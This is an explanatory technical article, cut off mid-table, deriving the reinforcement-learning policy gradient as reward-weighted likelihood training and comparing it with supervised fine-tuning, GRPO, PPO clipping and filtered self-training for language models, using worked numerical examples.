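# Policy gradient as supervised learning: how reinforcement learning and imitation differ in the source of their training samples

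## Language models as policies: demonstrations, rewards and sampling

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Developers first train the network to predict enormous amounts of existing text. They then fine-tune it, on far less material, to follow instructions, solve problems or write in a certain style. There are two main kinds of fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce responses that a person or another model wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (Woodward, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that most developers combine the two.

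Imitation learning and reinforcement learning use nearly the same formulas, even though imitation works by copying and reinforcement learning by trial and error.

### The probability of a response

Let x be a prompt and y a response made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to yₙ. The model gives a probability to y₁ after reading x, then to y₂ after reading x and y₁, and carries on in this way to the end. The probability of the whole response is the product:

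π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If the three tokens of a response have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the response has probability 0.36, their product. This product shrinks quickly as responses get longer. A response of a thousand tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability below one in 10⁴⁵. This is one reason to work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum with one term per token.

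The letter π stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns a probability to every action available in a situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that researchers commonly treat next-token distributions as policies. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that many implementations instead treat the entire response as one action. Both interpretations give the same π(y | x). The symbol π0 denotes the base model, which is the model before the fine-tuning under discussion.

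To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, feeds the longer text back in, and repeats until the model produces an end marker. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before each draw; at temperature 1 the draws follow π itself. Because the draws are random, responses to the same prompt vary, sometimes widely, which is why Woodward and colleagues made 100 attempts at every problem in their tests. On their easiest set of physics problems, the base model was right in about 39% of attempts but had roughly a 66% chance of solving a problem at least once in five tries. Reinforcement learning depends on this variation, because it needs better and worse responses to the same prompt.

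### Learning from demonstrations

A demonstration is a response that a person or another model wrote and that serves as a target to imitate. Call it d. The SFT loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative log-likelihood of the demonstration:

loss = −log π(d | x) = −[log π(d₁ | x) + log π(d₂ | x, d₁) + …]

Suppose the three-token response above is the demonstration. Its loss is −log 0.36, or about 1.02 in natural logs. If training raises the middle token's probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the response's probability becomes 0.648 and the loss falls to 0.43. Each token adds its own term to the loss, so training corrects the model at every step, but the model's context at each step is the demonstrator's earlier tokens rather than the ones it would have chosen.

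The loss weights every demonstration equally, whatever its quality, so the model is trained to copy a mistake just as much as the correct steps around it. Any selection for quality has to happen when the data is assembled. Woodward and colleagues, for example, had three larger models attempt each training problem five times and kept only the attempts that reached the right answer.

### Learning from a score

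Take the problem 5 + 2 × 3. The answer is 11, and a model that adds before it multiplies gets 21. Suppose a model answers 11 with probability 0.3, 21 with probability 0.6, and something else with probability 0.1. A verifier, which is a program or model that scores a finished response, compares the final answer with the correct one and returns a reward R of 1 or 0. The objective of reinforcement learning is the expected reward:

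J = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.3

The sum runs over all possible responses, and training also averages over prompts. With a reward of 1 or 0, J is the model's accuracy. Nobody can list all possible responses to a real prompt, so one estimates J, as Lambert describes, by sampling some responses from the model, scoring them and averaging the scores. Woodward and colleagues sampled 32 responses per prompt.

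Checking an answer is harder when a correct answer can be written in many algebraic forms. In the quantum field theory problems, the model had to write its final formula as a Python function. The checker ran this function and a reference solution on the same inputs, typically five, and gave a reward of 1 only if the outputs agreed on every input, with a default absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

A reward of this sort gives little information about where a response went wrong. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example of a model that wrongly answers 21 to an arithmetic question. Training makes that response less likely, but the score doesn't show whether the model got the order of operations or the arithmetic wrong. SFT, by contrast, supplies a target for every token.

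The SFT loss and J also depend on the model's parameters in different ways. The SFT loss is computed on fixed text, and the parameters change the probability the model assigns to that text. In J, each response has a fixed reward, and the parameters change which responses the model samples. The samples in reinforcement learning therefore shift as training proceeds.

### Where the samples come from

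The Stanford CS 224R lecture slides *Policy Gradients* define an update as on-policy if it uses only data from the current policy, and off-policy if it can reuse data from other, past policies. SFT on an expert's demonstrations is therefore off-policy, while reinforcement learning on samples from the current policy is on-policy.

A model can also train on samples from an older copy of itself, which falls between training on outside data and training on its own current samples. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model, includes all three arrangements in one table. SFT uses an outside dataset. Filtered self-training, also called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, draws responses from the initial model, keeps the correct ones and runs SFT on them. An "online" version draws the responses from the current model instead. These last two methods use the same filter and differ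 only in the age of the sampling model.

Samples can be more or less out of date. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang and Chen, 2026) studies a procedure that refreshes its samples once every S gradient steps. When S = 1, every step uses samples from the current model, and as S grows, the samples come from older copies of it. PPO and GRPO use fairly fresh samples. They may take several steps on one batch, and they correct for the drift by multiplying each sample by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the copy that produced it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) still calls these algorithms on-policy because the drift within a batch is small, although strictly only the first step on each batch is on-policy.

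*Post-Training, Finetuning, and Steering* (2026), which deals with data for robot policies, uses "on-policy" more loosely, to include data from the starting policy π0 even if training never collects any more. Filtered self-training from a frozen copy is on-policy by this definition but off-policy by the strict one. The strict definition is more useful here because it distinguishes the older copy from the current model, and much of the evidence concerns whether that difference matters.

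The source of the samples might matter because of a standard worry about demonstrations, which Thinking Machines describes. The student trains in contexts that the teacher creates. When it works alone, it makes early mistakes that the teacher never makes, and these carry it further from anything it saw in training. The student's own samples include its current mistakes, while samples from an older copy include the ones it used to make.

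### Two directions of KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they agree and positive otherwise, but it is not symmetric. The first distribution supplies the weights in the sum, so one can estimate the divergence by sampling from that distribution. Let p be a fixed distribution, such as a demonstrator's, and π the model in training. Forward KL, KL(p ‖ π), is an average over responses from p, and reverse KL, KL(π ‖ p), is an average over responses from π.

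A small case shows how much the order can matter. Suppose a demonstrator solves 5 + 2 × 3 with working half the time and without it half the time, apart from one slip in fifty. Compare two models:

| | Demonstrator | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "11", with working | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| "11", without working | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| "21" | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Forward KL | 0 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
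| Reverse KL | 0 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Expected reward | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Model A is closer to the demonstrator under forward KL, and model B is closer under reverse KL. Forward KL heavily penalises model B because it rarely gives the bare answer, which the demonstrator gives half the time. Model A says "21" far too often, which reverse KL heavily penalises. This is why forward KL is usually called "mode-covering" (it favours spreading over everything the demonstrator does) and reverse KL is called "mode-seeking" (it allows a model to settle on one good option).

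SFT minimises forward KL, as *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) writes it, because its loss averaged over many demonstrations equals the forward KL plus a constant that depends only on the demonstrator. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) pairs reinforcement learning with reverse KL, with the optimal policy replacing the demonstrator as the fixed distribution. This pairing holds exactly when the objective includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Without the penalty, the objective is expected reward alone, which is 0.98 for both the demonstrator and model B regardless of how they divide their correct answers.

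Both divergences are zero when the model matches p exactly. The table's distinction between the two directions therefore matters only when the model is not flexible enough to match p, or when training stops before it does.

### The claim

The claim at issue is that SFT and reinforcement learning share one update rule but differ in where their samples come from.

SFT and reinforcement learning use the same update rule. Each response in the batch contributes the parameter change that would most increase its log-probability, multiplied by a weight. The update is a small step in the direction of the sum of these contributions. In SFT, the responses are demonstrations and every weight is 1. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the responses, and the weight is the reward, or the reward minus an average. The Stanford slides call the reinforcement learning update an "Imitation gradient,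 but weighted by reward". *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) conversely describes SFT as a special case of the policy gradient, with a fixed dataset and a weight of 1.

This follows from the definitions of the loss and of J by a short derivation, so no experiment could overturn it. But the derivation does not quite establish the second half of the claim, because both the source of the samples and their weight in the formula change between the methods.

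The slots are not independent either. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) rewrites the SFT update as though the samples came from the model itself. This requires giving a sample that matches the demonstration d a weight of 1/π(d | x), and all other samples a weight of zero. A demonstration that the model would produce one time in fifty therefore gets a weight of 50.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows the same point by comparing the two methods' update rules for a simple classifier. If only the demonstrated answer earns a reward, the exact policy-gradient step points in the same direction as the SFT step, but its length is multiplied by the answer's current probability. The difference is modest at a probability of 0.3, but at 0.001 the SFT step is a thousand times as long, and the policy-gradient step barely changes the model.

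Only experiments can show whether the source of the samples explains what happens to trained models. The formula gives the direction of one step, which is not enough to determine how much a model will forget after thousands of steps or how well it will do on problems unlike those it trained on. Guesses based on the formula can be wrong. *Retaining by Doing* reports that SFT causes more forgetting than RL, although RL's mode-seeking objective might be expected to discard old abilities faster.

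A direct comparison of the two methods cannot separate the effect of the samples' source from that of their weights, because both change together, and usually the style of the text does too. Better experiments change one thing at a time. *DeepSeekMath* came close to this with a model of 1.3 billion parameters. Filtered self-training scored higher on two benchmarks when the samples came from the current model rather than the initial one. Switching from there to GRPO, which varies the weights and allows negative ones, improved scores again, but it also replaced a correctness rule with a learned reward model. *RL's Razor* (2025) studied forgetting, compared methods with and without negative weights, and concluded that training on the model's own samples was the critical factor. The source may therefore account for most of the difference in forgetting but only part of the improvement in scores.

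## Deriving the policy gradient as a weighted likelihood update

Let θ be the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The gradient ∇ of a quantity lists how fast that quantity changes as each parameter changes. A small step along the gradient raises the quantity more than a step of the same length in any other direction. SFT steps along the gradient of log π(d | x), the log-probability of a demonstration. Reinforcement learning steps along the gradient of J, the expected reward, which contains neither a demonstration nor a logarithm. A short derivation puts ∇J into the same form as the SFT gradient.

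### The log-derivative trick

For a single prompt x, the expected reward is:

J = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y)

The reward of a given response does not depend on θ, so only the probabilities have a gradient:

∇J = Σ R(x, y) ∇π(y | x)

This is correct but useless in practice. One cannot estimate the sum by sampling from the model, because its terms have lost the factor π(y | x) that makes a sum an average over samples. The derivative of the logarithm brings that factor back. By the chain rule, ∇log π = ∇π / π, and therefore ∇π = π ∇log π. Substituting gives:

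∇J = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)

With E for an average over random draws, the two methods now look like this:

Reinforcement learning: E over y from π of [ R(x, y) × ∇log π(y | x) ]

SFT: E over d from the demonstrations of [ 1 × ∇log π(d | x) ]

To estimate the first expression, a program samples responses from the model, multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by its reward, and averages the results. The reward enters only as a number, so the verifier doesn't need to be differentiable.

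The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so its gradient is also a sum over tokens, and every token gets the same weight R. Lambert gives a general version that also covers robots and games, where the probability of an episode includes the probabilities of the environment's responses to each action. The logarithm turns these into separate terms, whose gradient is zero because they do not depend on θ. For a language model, these terms are already zero, because the environment just appends the chosen token to the text.

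### Three answers, one of them correct

Suppose a model answers a question with A, B or C, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only C is correct. The model computes these probabilities from three raw scores, the logits, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. The gradient of log π(y) with respect to the logits is a vector with 1 in the position of y and 0 elsewhere, minus the vector of probabilities.

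SFT on a demonstration of C therefore moves the logits in the direction

(0, 0, 1) − (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) = (−0.7, −0.2, 0.9)

In reinforcement learning with one sample per step, the model draws A or B 90% of the time, so the reward is 0 and the update is zero. The other 10% of the time it draws C, and the update equals the SFT vector. The expected policy gradient is therefore 0.1 times the SFT vector, or (−0.07, −0.02, 0.09).

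So when the model produces the correct answer, C, the two methods take the same step. The factor of 0.1 is the probability that the model produces C. With eight samples per prompt, the chance that none of them is C is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. If C had a probability of 0.001, more than 99% of such batches would contain no correct answer, and the model would learn nothing from them.

For this one question, the comparison also holds for the model's parameters, since the same chain rule applies to both vectors. In a batch of many questions, reinforcement learning shrinks each question's SFT step by a different factor, depending on how likely the model already is to answer it correctly, so the summed update generally points in a different direction from the SFT update. Reinforcement learning gives relatively more weight to questions that the model can already sometimes answer.

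### The surrogate loss

Machine-learning software computes gradients automatically, but it needs a formula that contains θ. The average reward of a batch is no help, because it is an average of ones and zeros. Programmers therefore give the software a different function, the surrogate loss:

surrogate = −(1/N) Σ wᵢ log π(yᵢ | x)

The software treats the N samples yᵢ and their weights wᵢ as constants and differentiates only the log-probabilities. The loss gradient is then −(1/N) Σ wᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ | x), which is the sampled policy gradient with a minus sign, because software minimises losses. Stanford CS 224R calls this objective "weighted maximum likelihood".

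The surrogate has the right gradient, but its value is no measure of how well the model is doing. The three-answer example makes this easy to see. If the weights are the rewards, the surrogate averages −π(C) log π(C):

| Probability of C (accuracy) | Average surrogate loss |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.046 |
| 0.10 | 0.230 |
| 0.37 | 0.368 |
| 0.90 | 0.095 |

As the model improves from 1% to 37% accuracy, the "loss" rises eightfold. It then falls, but at 90% accuracy it is still higher than it was at 1%. In SFT, the dataset stays the same, so a lower loss means a better fit to the same text. In reinforcement learning, the loss is a new function at each step because the samples and their weights change.

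The gradient is still correct because it only needs to be correct at the parameters that produced the samples. There, the surrogate's negative gradient is on average Σ π R ∇log π, which equals ∇J. After the update, the samples come from a slightly older model, so the next step needs a new surrogate.

This works only if the samples are held fixed while the gradient is computed. Suppose someone instead used the averages in the table and minimised −π(C) log π(C) as an ordinary function of θ. At a probability of 0.1, this would make C less likely, when the reward should make it more likely. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, take the same precaution in a general loss that covers SFT and several of its variants. They evaluate the coefficients at the current parameters and freeze them while computing the gradient. They call the result a gradient surrogate and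 warn that its value need not equal that of the original objective.

### Why the reward has to enter somewhere

Since the two updates differ in both the samples and the weights, one might try to change the samples alone: let the model write its own responses, keep all of them, and give each a weight of 1, as in SFT. The expected update is then

Σ π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

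The probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. In the three-answer example, drawing A pushes the logits by (0.3, −0.2, −0.1), drawing B by (−0.7, 0.8, −0.1) and drawing C by (−0.7, −0.2, 0.9). Weighted by the answers' probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, these changes sum to zero. They still sum to zero if all three are multiplied by the same constant.

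The model can drift even though the update is zero on average. A batch that happens to contain too many As makes A more likely, so the next batch is likely to contain more As too. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) describes a related problem in a unit with two possible outputs, both of which earn positive rewards. Each time the unit produces an output, that output becomes more likely. The unit therefore performs a random walk biased towards the better output, with some probability of settling permanently on the worse one. With a constant weight, the random walk is unbiased.

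SFT gets away with constant weights because its samples come from somebody else. If a demonstrator gives the three answers with probabilities p, the expected SFT update on the logits is p − π. It vanishes only when the model already matches the demonstrator. The information about what to learn therefore lies in the choice of text in SFT, while in on-policy reinforcement learning it lies entirely in the weights. This is a real problem for the idea that the two methods differ only in where their samples come from. If one swaps the source and changes nothing else, there is nothing left to learn. (Filtered self-training is no exception, since throwing out the wrong responses amounts to giving them a weight of 0.)

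### Baselines

The zero result also has a practical use. If one subtracts the same number b from every reward, the expected update changes by b times zero. Yet the individual weights can change a lot. In the example the average reward is 0.1, and subtracting it gives:

| Answer | Probability | Weight without baseline | Weight with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 |
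| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |

The three answers now contribute, in order, (−0.021, 0.014, 0.007), (0.014, −0.016, 0.002) and (−0.063, −0.018, 0.081) to the expected update. The total is still (−0.07, −0.02, 0.09). But every sample now changes the model, and the wrong answers now have negative weights, so when the model samples A, the update makes A less likely.

It follows that negative weights are not by themselves a sign that a method optimises something different. The same objective has one estimator with no negative weights and another in which nine samples out of ten have one. What changes is the noise. With one sample per step, the variance of the update, added up over the three logits, falls from about 0.121 to 0.098, or by nearly a fifth. (Whether negative weights matter in real runs, where batches are finite and steps pile up, is a question for experiments.)

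Subtracting a baseline can help far more when all the rewards lie on one side of zero. Stanford CS 224R gives the example of a simulated humanoid whose reward is its forward speed. In four attempts it falls forwards, stumbles forwards, walks and runs. All four attempts get a positive reward, so without a baseline the update makes all of them more likely, including the fall. Subtracting the average reward gives below-average attempts negative weights.

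A baseline cannot add information that the reward lacks. In another example from the same slides, a robot has to fold a jacket. One attempt succeeds and three get zero reward, even though the robot folded the sleeves in one of the three and never touched the jacket in another. Subtracting a constant baseline gives all three failures the same negative weight.

The baseline can depend on the prompt but not on the response whose weight it adjusts. A common choice in language-model training is to sample several responses to a prompt and compare each response's reward with the average reward of the others, which Lambert calls REINFORCE Leave One Out. Including the response's own reward in the average breaks this rule, but the effect is harmless because it only shrinks every weight by the factor (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of responses. With eight responses, the expected step is seven-eighths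 as long and points in the same direction.

No theorem shows that the average reward is the best baseline. Williams notes that the proof that the update is correct on average holds for any valid baseline, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another. The baseline that minimizes variance is a different quantity, which is harder to estimate and gave only a slight gain in speed in early simulations.

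### Group-normalised weights

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced, samples a group of responses to each prompt. To get each response's weight, it subtracts the group's average reward from the response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 2 of 8 responses are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A correct response gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight weights add up to zero.

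| Correct out of 8 | Weight if correct | Weight if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | no effect | no effect |

So a rare success gets a large positive weight, and a rare failure gets a large negative one. When all eight responses get the same reward, every difference from the average is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the policy gradient.

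Unlike subtracting a baseline, dividing by the standard deviation changes the expected update. If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, then with a large group the division multiplies that prompt's policy gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)). The multiplier is 2 at p = 0.5, about 3.3 at p = 0.1 and about 10 at p = 0.01. Very hard and very easy prompts therefore get more weight than they would if the objective were plain accuracy. In this limit, the algorithm performs gradient ascent on the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts, instead of the average of p. Both objectives increase when accuracy on a single prompt improves and the rest stay the same, but they can favor different trade-offs when improving one prompt hurts another.

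The GRPO formula also divides each response's contribution by its length, which the exact policy gradient does not do. As a result, a token in a 1,000-token response gets a tenth of the weight of a token in an equally rewarded 100-token response.

### What clipping changes

After the first step on a batch, the samples come from an older policy, π_old. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each sample by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. For whole responses, this ratio soon becomes unusable because it is a product over tokens. In a 1,000-token response, the ratio is about 21,000 if every token has become 1% more likely, and about 0.00004 if every token has become 1% less likely.

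PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO use a separate ratio r for each token, which is only an approximation because it ignores the changed probability of the text leading up to the token. They then limit how far the ratio can matter. With A for the advantage and ε for a small constant, the objective for a token is

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range by the nearest end of the range. In terms of weights, the effect is as follows. While the objective uses the unclipped ratio, the token's log-probability gradient has weight r × A. Once the clipped value takes over, the objective no longer depends on θ and the weight is 0. For a positive advantage this happens when r exceeds 1 + ε, and for a negative advantage when r falls below 1 − ε.

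When ε = 0.2, a token in a good response that had probability 0.1 when the model sampled it can be pushed up to 0.12 before its weight drops to zero. If its probability was 0.9, clipping never takes effect, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. Clipping stops the batch from pushing a token further in the same direction once it passes the limit, but it does not undo a step that overshoots.

The ratio and the clip have no effect on the first step after sampling, when every ratio is 1. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so its GRPO run reduces to the plain weighted-likelihood form. Clipping can also be used outside reinforcement learning. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* applies it to demonstrations, where a token gets no weight once its probability has risen too far above its probability under a recent copy of the model.

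### Replaying a run as a dataset

The derivation covers a single step, but it also has a consequence for whole training runs. Suppose someone records every sampled response in a reinforcement learning run, the final weight on each token (after normalisation, clipping and any penalty) and the order of the batches. They then train a fresh copy of the starting model on this record as a supervised dataset, with the weighted log-likelihood as the loss and the same optimiser settings. This second run uses no verifier, and the new model generates no text.

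The result is the same model. Before the first step the two copies have identical parameters. The first update depends only on those parameters, the recorded responses and the recorded weights, so after it the copies are still identical. The same holds for the second step and all later ones. (Small differences in rounding could make two real runs diverge, but they could do that to two runs of ordinary SFT as well.)

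*DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 responses to each, so the record of a single pass would contain about 9.2 million responses. It would still be only text and numbers, and the reward affected the model only through them. Anyone who claims that reinforcement learning changes a model in a way that no supervised training could has to explain how that change happens.

The sampling was still necessary. Nobody could have written the file in advance, since the responses in batch 900 come from the model as it stood after 899 updates, and their weights depend on how well it was doing by then. The guarantee also holds only for this starting model and this batch order. Shuffling the batches would train the model on responses it would not yet produce, with weights calibrated to a later stage. A different model trained on the file would be learning from another model's samples,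 so its training would be off-policy from the first step. The replay argument rules out a difference in the kind of update, but leaves open whether a dataset made by the model as it learns has special properties.

### From REINFORCE to one table for all methods

Williams published the update for small networks of randomly firing units. The name REINFORCE is an acronym for its formula: reward increment = nonnegative factor × offset reinforcement × characteristic eligibility. The nonnegative factor is the learning rate, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline, and the characteristic eligibility is the derivative of the log-probability of the unit's output. For a unit that outputs 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the eligibility of the connection from an input is (output − p) × input. Logistic regression, a standard supervised method, would take the same step if the output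 were the correct label.

The 1992 paper also covers a setting used to train today's language models. In its episodic version, a network acts for several time steps, receives one reward at the end, and adds up the eligibilities of all the steps. Williams reported that this version learned especially slowly because it spreads credit or blame evenly over everything the network did. GRPO does the same with a response's tokens when only the finished response is scored.

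The comparison with supervised learning became a standard way to teach policy gradients. Karpathy (2016), in the essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trains a network to play the video game Pong, using the move the network sampled in place of the missing label and scaling the loss by the game's outcome. If the network wins 12 games out of 100, with 200 moves in each, 2,400 moves get a weight of +1 and 17,600 get a weight of −1. Good moves in lost games get the wrong sign, but over many games, good moves occur more often in wins than bad moves do.

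In *Reinforcement Learning*, a set of Berkeley lecture slides, Levine compares code for supervised learning and policy gradients. The supervised program computes the cross-entropy between the actions and the network's predictions. The policy-gradient program is nearly identical, but an added line multiplies each term by an estimate of the reward to come. On the slide after the code, Levine warns that this "isn't the same as supervised learning" because the gradients are very noisy. He suggests considering much larger batches and expects the learning rate to be hard to set.

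*DeepSeekMath* extended the comparison from two methods to six. It writes the gradient of each as an average of log-probability gradients times a "gradient coefficient", the quantity called the weight here, and sorts the methods by where their data comes from, what supplies the reward and how the coefficient depends on it:

| Method | Source of responses | Source of reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
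| SFT | Fixed dataset | None | 1 |
| Filtered self-training | Initial model | Correctness rule | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong |
| DPO | Pairs from the initial model | Correctness rule | Positive for the better response, negative for the worse |
| Online filtered self-training | Current model | Correctness rule | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong |
| PPO | Current model | Reward model | Advantage, using a learned estimate of future reward |
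| GRPO | Current model | Reward model | Group-normalised reward plus a KL term |

DPO (direct preference optimization) trains on fixed pairs of responses, one better than the other. It gives the two responses equal and opposite weights that depend on the model's progress. The weights start at 0.5 for the better response and −0.5 for the worse one, and shrink towards zero as the model learns to separate the pair.

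The KL term in the last row penalises moving away from a reference model by adding β(π_ref/π − 1) to the weight of each token, where π_ref is the reference model's probability for the token and β was 0.04 in the experiments. The term is −0.02 for a token that has become twice as likely as under the reference model, and +0.04 for one that has become half as likely. These corrections are small next to a group-normalised reward of 1.73, but the term reaches almost +4 for a token that has become a hundred times less likely.

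The table describes every method, including SFT, as a direct or simplified form of reinforcement learning. Karpathy had instead described reinforcement learning as a modified kind of supervised learning, and the algebra supports both descriptions equally.

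## How sampling from the model itself changes the objective

Where training ends depends on how the samples and weights change between steps, and here SFT and reinforcement learning differ a great deal. For a single question with a fixed list of answers, the expected SFT update on the logits is p − π, so SFT stops at the demonstrator's distribution p, wrong answers included. The expected policy-gradient update to the logit of answer i is

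πᵢ × (Rᵢ − J)

where J is the model's current average reward. The policy gradient has no distribution to match. It vanishes when all the answers that the model still gives earn the same reward, and if a better answer has even a little probability left, its share grows until it displaces the rest.

### Repeated reweighting

Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, and a grader gives one a reward of 1 and the other 0.5. A developer samples many responses, multiplies each one's log-likelihood by its reward, and trains until the model fits the weighted data. The better answer now has probability 2/3. More training on the same weighted data changes nothing, because the model already fits it. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of training as fitting the model to a reward-weighted version of whatever distribution produced the samples.

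Now suppose the developer draws fresh samples from the new model and weights those. The better answer appears twice as often and each copy counts double, so the ratio becomes 4 to 1. Each further round doubles it again:

| Rounds | Better answer | Worse answer | Ratio | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 to 1 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 2 to 1 | 0.833 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 4 to 1 | 0.900 |
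| 3 | 0.889 | 0.111 | 8 to 1 | 0.944 |
| 5 | 0.970 | 0.030 | 32 to 1 | 0.985 |

After k rounds, the probability of a response is proportional to π0(y) × R(y)ᵏ. Each round is ordinary supervised learning weighted by the same rewards. One round shifts probability toward higher-scoring responses, and after many rounds only the top-scoring one remains. If two responses are equally likely at the start and have rewards of 1 and 0.99, the first is about 2.7 times as likely as the second after 100 rounds and about 150 times as likely after 500. This happens even if the difference of 0.01 comes from a quirk of the verifier. A response that the base model never gives stays at zero probability, however high its reward.

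### Filtered self-training as a lower bound

Filtered self-training is the version of this procedure with rewards of 0 and 1. It maximises the likelihood of a dataset, so it isn't obvious that it also raises the expected reward. The proof introduces a second distribution over responses, q, which stands for the training data:

log J = log Σ q(y) × [π(y) R(y) / q(y)] ≥ Σ q(y) × log [π(y) R(y) / q(y)]

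The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). We write F for the right-hand side, which is a lower bound on log J. Since log J rises whenever J does, maximising log J also maximises J, the reinforcement learning objective.

F depends on both the model π and the data distribution q. With q fixed, the only term that involves the model is Σ q(y) log π(y), which is the SFT objective on data from q. With the model fixed, F equals the average of log R under q, minus KL(q ‖ π). The q that maximises this is π(y)R(y)/J, at which the lower bound F equals log J. When rewards are 0 or 1, sampling from the model and removing the wrong responses produces data from this q.

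In a round of filtered self-training, filtering first makes F equal to log J, and SFT on the filtered responses then raises F. Since log J can't be below F, it ends the round at least as high as it started.

*Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data* (Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta, 2020) describes reinforcement learning in general as alternating between improving the data and imitating it. Statisticians call this alternation expectation–maximisation. Dayan and Hinton applied it to reinforcement learning in 1997, and Peters and Schaal developed it into reward-weighted regression in 2007. Filtering is only one way to improve the data. The paper also mentions keeping the best 10% of attempts by a noisy copy of the policy, or reweighting old attempts by their reward. It cautions that although supervised learning is usually more stable than reinforcement learning, repeated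 supervised learning may be less stable than a single run on fixed data.

The guarantee assumes unlimited samples. With only a few correct responses per prompt, SFT can make those responses more likely while making other correct responses that the model happened not to produce less likely. F computed on those few samples no longer bounds the true J.

At the moment of filtering, the SFT gradient on the correct samples and the policy gradient point in the same direction. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) shows that if N₊ of N samples are correct, the policy-gradient step is N₊/N times the SFT step on the correct ones. With 2 correct out of 8, it is a quarter as long. Afterwards, filtered self-training keeps fitting the old responses, while policy-gradient training samples new ones.

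For rewards of 0 and 1, the policy gradient is the model's success rate times the average log-likelihood gradient over its own correct responses. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes SFT as the same expression with the success rate replaced by 1 and the model's correct responses replaced by an expert's. The first change preserves the training signal on problems the model can't solve, and the second changes which solution it learns.

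Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, use a related bound for a dataset that never gets refreshed. Let π_ref be the distribution that produced it. Because u ≥ 1 + log u for every positive u,

J = Σ π_ref(y) R(y) × [π(y)/π_ref(y)] ≥ Σ π_ref(y) R(y) × [1 + log (π(y)/π_ref(y))]

The right-hand side is a constant plus the reward-weighted log-likelihood, so SFT on curated data raises a lower bound on expected reward. The bound is exact when π equals π_ref and loosens as π moves away from π_ref. If refitting raises a model's accuracy from 30% to 100% while keeping its correct responses in the same proportions, each of those responses becomes 3.33 times as likely, but the bound guarantees an accuracy of only 0.3 × (1 + log 3.33), or about 66%.

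Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by giving more weight to responses the model has come to favour, using the ratio π/π_ref. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* ran this method as a baseline with the weights kept between 0.2 and 1.8, so the baseline only partly corrects for a model that has moved far from its data.

### Two correct answers

A rise in accuracy does not determine which correct answers the model keeps producing. Take the earlier answers A, B and C, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but let B and C both be correct, so that J is now 0.3.

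| Training | First update to the logits of A, B, C | End point |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on an expert who only writes C | (−0.70, −0.20, +0.90) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Filtering once, then exact refitting | (−0.70, +0.47, +0.23) | (0, 2/3, 1/3) |
| Policy gradient | (−0.21, +0.14, +0.07) | B takes nearly everything |

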